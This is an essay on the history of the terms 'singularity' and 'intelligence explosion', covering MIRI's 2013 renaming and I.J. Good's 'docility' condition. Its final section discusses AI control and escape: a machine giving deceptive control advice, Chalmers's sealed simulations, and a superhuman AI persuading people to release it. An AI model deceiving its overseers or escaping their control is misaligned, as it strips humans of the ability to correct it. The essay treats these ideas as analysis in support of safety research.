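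*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) gives a more deliberate explanation. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue for three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, but a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

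They then explain that they are not defending several ideas people associated with "singularity". For example, they wouldn't tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps can be improbable even when each step is likely. If ten independent steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 35 per cent. The same problem limits the three claims, because the danger in the third depends on the first two, but three broad claims are much easier to defend than a timetable for the rest of the century.

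The new wording didn't replace "singularity" everywhere at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter appeared in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. In a companion paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser ended the abstract with both Good's term and Vinge's: "an intelligence explosion or 'technological singularity'".

Muehlhauser also changed the title of his introductory book. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as head of the Singularity Institute, calls it *Facing the Singularity*. One of its chapters was called "Intelligence Explosion", and he had withdrawn and rewritten it because he wasn't happy with the first version. By April 2013 the book itself was called *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013) announced that readers could pay what they wanted and that the proceeds would fund the institute's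 research.

He revised the opening too. In the older version, machines surpass human intelligence some time this century "and the human era will be over", which closely echoes Vinge's 1993 essay. One reader had objected that a good outcome might deserve to be called the beginning of a humane era. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* he cut that clause, and in the next sentence he calls the event "the 'intelligence explosion'".

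But that sentence describes machines surpassing human levels of intelligence and ability, which in Good's argument happens before the explosion and makes it possible. Somebody could believe that machines will overtake people and still doubt that they will go on to improve themselves rapidly. Muehlhauser's new opening therefore used Good's phrase without Good's argument, and he was starting to use the phrase loosely, as people had done with the word it replaced.

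Yudkowsky used the phrase more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He begins with Good's 1965 paper and describes his subject as the "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself, much as an investor reinvests interest. He looks for evidence in the evolution of human brains and the efficiency of human civilisation, and considers whether an explosion would be local or distributed.

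In 2007 Yudkowsky stated the school's strong claim as each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement. In 2013 he distinguished what people would like to know about the returns from what they could probably work out, and he called the subject "an open problem". The later use of Good's phrase is better because it names a process that might or might not happen. Including rapid growth in the definition makes it harder to ask whether the growth would be rapid.

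### The search for Good's papers

While the institute was changing its wording, Muehlhauser and other LessWrong members were collecting Good's writings. The file address of the copy of Good's 1965 paper on Muehlhauser's website suggests that he uploaded it in February 2011, and the Internet Archive saved it that November. The copy contains the same unresolved note about a missing superscript as the 1999 online edition, so it is probably the same transcription.

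On 31 March 2012 Muehlhauser published his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which covers ideas up to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe. One LessWrong member contributed a 1952 passage by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, which he thought "nearly suggests" Good's intelligence explosion. McCulloch was describing von Neumann's proposal for machines that assemble copies of themselves. He pointed out that such a machine could learn, and could therefore make other machines better adapted to its environment. The passage falls short of Good's idea because better adaptation doesn't have to mean more intelligence. Animals have been adapting for hundreds of millions of years, mostly without becoming much cleverer. McCulloch also gave no reason for the improvements to speed up.

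Good's 1970 paper, in which he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, was behind a journal's paywall. Somebody, probably Muehlhauser, asked LessWrong for a copy in 2012. One member offered to request it and expected it within three days, but the copy that arrived seems to have come through Reddit. According to *LessWrong Help Desk* (2014), 87 per cent of requests on the site succeeded in 2012, and the members VincentYu and gwern were among those who had found many papers. Either may have helped with Good's paper, but it is unclear whether either did.

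The 1970 paper had once attracted some attention because Good let slip a few details of his secret wartime work. One commenter thought it odd that nobody had cited it for its discussion of machine superintelligence in over forty years, and noticed that Good's proposed association sounded like the Singularity Institute. If the paper had gone unnoticed, Yudkowsky and his co-founders had set up something like Good's association without knowing that he had suggested it. Good had also hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, and another reader replied "Sorry, Jack" because it still hadn't happened in 2012.

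LessWrong members also looked for Good's work from 1959. One asked for an old IBM report and did not know where to find it. The search was useful because Muehlhauser and Salamon cite works by Good from 1959, 1965, 1970 and 1982, while Vinge and Kurzweil had relied on his famous paragraph. Readers who followed these references could see how much more Good had written about the dangers.

The search may also have made Good's phrase more attractive. An argument that a colleague of Turing's published in 1959 was harder to dismiss as a fad than one people associated with a 2005 best-seller. Nobody at the institute gave this as a reason for changing the wording, but people discussing what to call the organisation did notice that Good's name sounded respectable.

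### "The I.J. Good Institute"

On 19 June 2012 somebody at the institute, probably Muehlhauser again, posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* on LessWrong. The staff had already asked readers to help name a separate organisation that would teach rationality, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, and a reader had come up with "Center for Applied Rationality".

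The writer illustrated the problem with the old name by describing how a potential supporter had sent a summary of the institute's work to an AI researcher and asked if these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity", apparently didn't read the summary, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, although the summary didn't mention accelerating change and the institute's researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's Law. The writer also mentioned a British friend who never used "singularity" when talking about the risks of AI, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

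This is thin evidence, and at least one commenter objected to taking such an expensive step because of anecdotes. Others supplied more anecdotes. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute purely because of its name. Another had tried explaining that there were several kinds of singularity, and found that this sounded like "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with technology curves. If that was typical, Yudkowsky's three schools would not have saved the word, because outsiders who thought the subject was silly wouldn't have listened to the distinctions.

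One person defended the old name, pointing out that it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas about the far future. Such people had helped the organisation build a movement, but they were less useful if it now wanted to persuade AI researchers, some of whom might be put off by the word "singularity".

According to the post, "singularity" used to mean an intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence, or an event horizon, until Kurzweil's success in 2005 changed its meaning. Yudkowsky, however, had named only the event horizon as the original meaning, and the early record supports him. The institute was therefore returning to "intelligence explosion", a phrase that predated Vinge's use of "singularity" and had always had the same meaning, rather than restoring the original meaning of "singularity".

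"The I.J. Good Institute" was one of four possible names in the post. One reader thought it sounded the most prestigious, but several others weren't impressed:

- One would have assumed that Good had founded it.
- One had no idea what "IJ" stood for.
- One would have suspected a philanthropic or religious organisation.
- One described Good as "some guy who wrote a paper in 1965".

Another commenter guessed that none of his friends outside LessWrong had heard of Good. A comment thread is weak evidence, but the commenters were unusually interested in the dangers of AI. If some of them didn't recognise Good's name, it would have meant little to potential donors.

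### The Summit changes hands

According to the post, the institute almost certainly wouldn't change its name within a year. It changed its name seven months later, probably because of the sale of the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies, bought the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations.

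The sale also removed a practical obstacle. In June a reader had suggested splitting the institute in two, with one part running the Summit under the old name and the other working on the risks of AI. Somebody replied that the Summit brought in a lot of the institute's revenue. The institute gave up that income when it sold the Summit, and it put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a team to work on Friendly AI.

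Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in the institute's operations since the Summit began. He told supporters in the newsletter that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement and would now spend a much larger share of its money on research. In November it had held a week-long workshop where Yudkowsky and three mathematically minded colleagues worked on a single problem in Friendly AI. The participants thought their result was worth one to three papers. This kind of work had little to do with what most people expected from the name "Singularity Institute".

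The same newsletter also described research that was awkward for the accelerating change school. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, including 95 about when it would arrive. Many forecasters expected AI in 15 to 25 years, whatever decade they wrote in, and there was little evidence that experts did better than anyone else. Good's forecasts from 1958, 1962 and 1970 fit this pattern, at about 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. The institute could hardly publish this result and also claim to know the date of the singularity from a curve, but it could still argue for an intelligence explosion, since that argument doesn't depend on a date.

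MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013, though Timelines Wiki dates the change to 2012, when the institute agreed to it. The institute said it dropped the old name because of brand confusion and chose a general one mainly because of market research. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that its work could change over time. The staff liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and thought it suited their move towards technical research.

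The institute didn't mention Kurzweil's curves in the announcement or admit that the old name had become embarrassing, because that would have been rude to Singularity University, which had just bought its conference. But the discussion in June shows that the institute was worried about the word "Singularity" months before the sale, so the agreement with Singularity University probably determined the timing of the change more than the decision to make it.

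The researchers' advice also explains why the institute didn't put "intelligence explosion" in its name. The phrase would have ended the confusion with Kurzweil, but it would still have committed everyone who worked there to a disputed theory. Some of MIRI's research didn't depend on that theory. Even a machine that became dangerous slowly, with people doing most of the work of improving it, would need the right goals, and a mathematician could work on that problem at MIRI without believing Good's argument.

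### The two phrases since then

People who work on AI safety have largely adopted the wording that Muehlhauser promoted. They now seldom use "singularity", and when they explain the word they tend to distinguish the same three ideas that Yudkowsky did in 2007: acceleration, self-improvement and unpredictability. They still use "intelligence explosion", often mentioning Good. Forethought put the phrase in the title of its 2025 paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Kurzweil kept "singularity" in the title of his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

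Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, avoided both terms in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a claim about what would happen if somebody built a superhuman AI, whether or not the AI became superhuman by improving itself.

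## What became of Good's condition that the machine be docile?

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most writers who quote the passage leave out this condition, usually by stopping after "ever make", which makes the claim look unconditional. At least one of these writers later proposed a very similar condition.

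### What the condition asks for

Barrat takes the clause to mean that people won't know how to control the machine, so the machine will have to tell them. This seems right, since people who already knew wouldn't need its advice. But Good also requires the machine to be docile, meaning willing to give that advice. The word "enough" makes docility a matter of degree, so a machine could be stubborn about many things and still meet the condition, as long as it honestly told people how to control it.

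If the machine refuses to tell people how to control it, they still have to invent a way themselves, against the wishes of something far cleverer than any of them. So Good's claim that the machine would be the last thing people need to invent is probably false without the condition that it be docile.

The word "need" also rules out a grimmer meaning of "last invention", that nobody will be left to invent anything else. Afflictor's blog post *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make* reproduces part of a University of Cambridge article that loses this distinction by calling the machine the last invention that mankind "will ever make". Campaigne had kept the distinction in 1964 with "will ever have to make".

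Right after stating the condition, Good says it is curious that people make "this point" so seldom outside science fiction. He could mean the point about control or the whole argument. He probably means the intelligence explosion, because his next two paragraphs are about a fictional machine that won't design a better one and about Bowden overlooking the explosion.

### Is the condition circular?

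Good seems to make control depend on itself:

1. People can safely leave inventing to the machine only if they can control it.
2. They need the machine to tell them how.
3. They can trust what it tells them only if it is already docile.

A machine that had the goal of escaping human control would have good reason to recommend a control method that didn't work. People would hardly need the method if they already had a machine they could trust completely.

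Good's condition isn't quite circular, because a machine could be docile now without staying under control for ever. Similarly, a sober man can tell his friends to take away his car keys before he starts drinking. Good wrote "keep it under control", which suggests that people have control at first and might lose it later.

**Only the first machine has to be docile.** This reading fits Good's sentence best, because "the machine" there is the first ultraintelligent one. It also fits his plan for a human to instruct the machine and later be taught by it. "Docile" comes from the Latin for "teach" and used to mean teachable, so Good may have had in mind a machine that learns well and then teaches well.

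Good's condition covers advice on controlling the first ultraintelligent machine but doesn't mention its successors, all of which he expected ultraintelligent machines to design. An explosion could also come from one machine improving itself "out of all recognition", but that route is no safer, because the machine's docility might change too. People would therefore have to ask for the advice early, and it would have to work for machines that didn't exist yet.

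**People can check the advice.** Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a machine proposes two factors of an enormous number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. If advice about control were like this, the machine would only have to be docile enough to answer, and people wouldn't have to trust it.

People who try to defeat a method of control and fail learn only that they can't defeat it, and the machine is cleverer than they are. A mathematical proof that the method works would be better, because a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Chalmers describes Yudkowsky's similar hope for AI that can be proved always to have benign values and to create only systems that share them. Chalmers thinks it optimistic to expect the first human-level AI to come about this way, but he accepts it as an ideal to aim for. Even a perfect proof would show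 only that the machine met people's definition of "under control", so it wouldn't help if that definition was wrong.

**People secure control before the explosion.** They could stop the first machine from designing others until they had learned how to control it. Chalmers calls this kind of plan a "cautious intelligence explosion". The designers give the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and then decide whether to continue. The next generation starts with the same aversion, so it doesn't immediately create another.

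Chalmers would also keep early systems in simulated worlds, with as little information about the real one as possible. He admits that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, since people couldn't observe what was happening inside it. Once a system can communicate, it can offer to cure diseases or end poverty if somebody lets it out. Chalmers thinks a machine far beyond human level would know what to say and would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, so he recommends simulated worlds mainly for the early stages.

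This reading has the least support in Good's paper. He doesn't suggest holding the machine back, and he defines it as already far surpassing every human, so people would have to practise on something weaker. He most likely meant that the first machine should be docile. His plan would be much safer, though, if people also got the advice before the machine designed anything.

### Who kept the condition?

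The table compares eleven later uses of Good's "last invention" line. Most are by writers already discussed in this history. The others are *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) from the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, an article in Time, lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame and a book summary from Unearned Wisdom (2025). The e-book service Bookmate has the passage from Bostrom's 2014 book. The last three columns show what else each writer includes from Good when quoting or paraphrasing the line.

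| Text | "Last invention" | Docility condition | Opening sentence on survival | Remark on science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigne, 1964 | yes | no | no | no |
| Vinge, *The coming technological singularity*, 1993 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | yes | no | no | no |
| Bostrom, 2005 | yes | no | no | no |
| Chalmers, 2010 | yes | no | no | no |
| Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012 | yes | no | no | no |
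| Barrat, 2013 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bostrom, 2014 (Bookmate) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unearned Wisdom, 2025 | yes | no | no | no |
| Time | yes | no | no | no |
| University of Notre Dame | yes | no | no | no |

None of the writers in the table keeps Good's remark that people seldom make the point outside science fiction. Barrat instead quotes a later passage, in which Good insists that his remarks about the machine's social effects deserve emphasis outside science fiction.

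Vinge omits the remark in *The coming technological singularity*, using an ellipsis to join the famous paragraph to Good's conclusions. His quotation therefore contains the "last invention" line twice, first with the condition and then without it.

Chalmers and Kurzweil both leave out the condition and put a full stop where Good has a comma, so their readers can't tell that his sentence continues. Barrat also omits the condition the first time he quotes the paragraph, but he marks the cut with an ellipsis and restores the missing words soon afterwards.

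### Was Barrat right?

Barrat claims that the condition and the paper's opening sentence "almost always get left out". A few lines later he calls the condition "frequently omitted", which is weaker and closer to the evidence.

Apart from Barrat, two of the ten writers in the table keep the condition, Vinge in his essay and Bostrom in his 2014 book. But some of the ten probably copied from others. Unearned Wisdom summarises Kurzweil's book and repeats his shortened quotation. Philosophical Disquisitions and the University of Notre Dame slides both discuss Chalmers, and their quotations stop exactly where his does. The slides also call the author "L.J. Good" and date his article to 1957, so whoever made them probably didn't have the original to hand.

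Without these three, two of the seven texts keep the condition. If writers dropped it nine times out of ten, a random sample of seven would include at least two complete quotations about 15 per cent of the time. The count is therefore only weak evidence against "almost always", and these seven aren't a random sample.

Campaigne's omission may not count either, because he probably relied on a 1963 draft. Good amended the paper slightly in 1964 and could have added the condition then.

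In Barrat's favour, Bostrom's complete quotation came out a year after Barrat's book. Of the six texts in the table dated before the book, only Vinge's essay keeps the condition, but it is a large exception because so many people read it. The condition is also in Vinge's revised version and in the copy of the essay among Kurzweil's writings online.

Barrat has a stronger case about Good's opening sentence, that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early. None of the other ten texts includes it. Outside those texts, Lukasiewicz repeated it almost word for word in 1974, and the Cambridge article that Afflictor reproduces mentions that survival depended on the machine. But the sentence comes two pages before the famous paragraph, so a writer can leave it out and still quote the whole paragraph accurately, whereas omitting the condition that the machine be docile requires ending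 the quotation mid-sentence.

The two omissions also change Good's meaning in opposite directions. He sounds convinced that people can't do without the machine if only the opening sentence is restored, and worried about keeping it under control if only the condition is restored. Without either, the paragraph is a forecast about machines, with little about what happens to people except that their intelligence is left far behind.

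### What replaced docility

Vinge repeated Good's words but doubted that control was possible. In *The coming technological singularity* he denied that such a machine would be humankind's "tool" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that intelligence is inherently impossible to control.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to have suitable goals rather than to be obedient. A Friendly AI would help people because it wanted to, and would ideally correct its programmers' mistakes about what was good for them.

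Bostrom made control a research problem that people should solve before anyone builds a superintelligence. Good had expected the machine to supply the solution.

Chalmers considered an AI that is close to docile, one that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step but an unstable one, because somebody would eventually build machines with goals, if only by copying human brains. For those machines, he suggested making as sure as possible that the first generation beyond human level shares our values, and then leaving "the question of how best to perpetuate those values to them".

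Chalmers's proposal is very like the condition he left out when he quoted Good. He asks for shared values where Good asked for docility, but in both cases people have to get the first machines right. Both then rely on the machines to work out how to keep things that way, because people can't do it themselves.

His version has the same weakness. If the first machines' values are slightly wrong, they will preserve the mistake. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He wouldn't expect people to survive it in the long run. Even machines with the right values might face an emergency that forced them to create a powerful successor before they could get its values right.

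Chalmers also considers Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values its makers gave it because it had found better ones. Docility would then be harder to achieve and perhaps less desirable. Chalmers is more inclined to agree with David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything. On Hume's view, greater intelligence wouldn't correct a machine's values, so people would have to get them right at the start.
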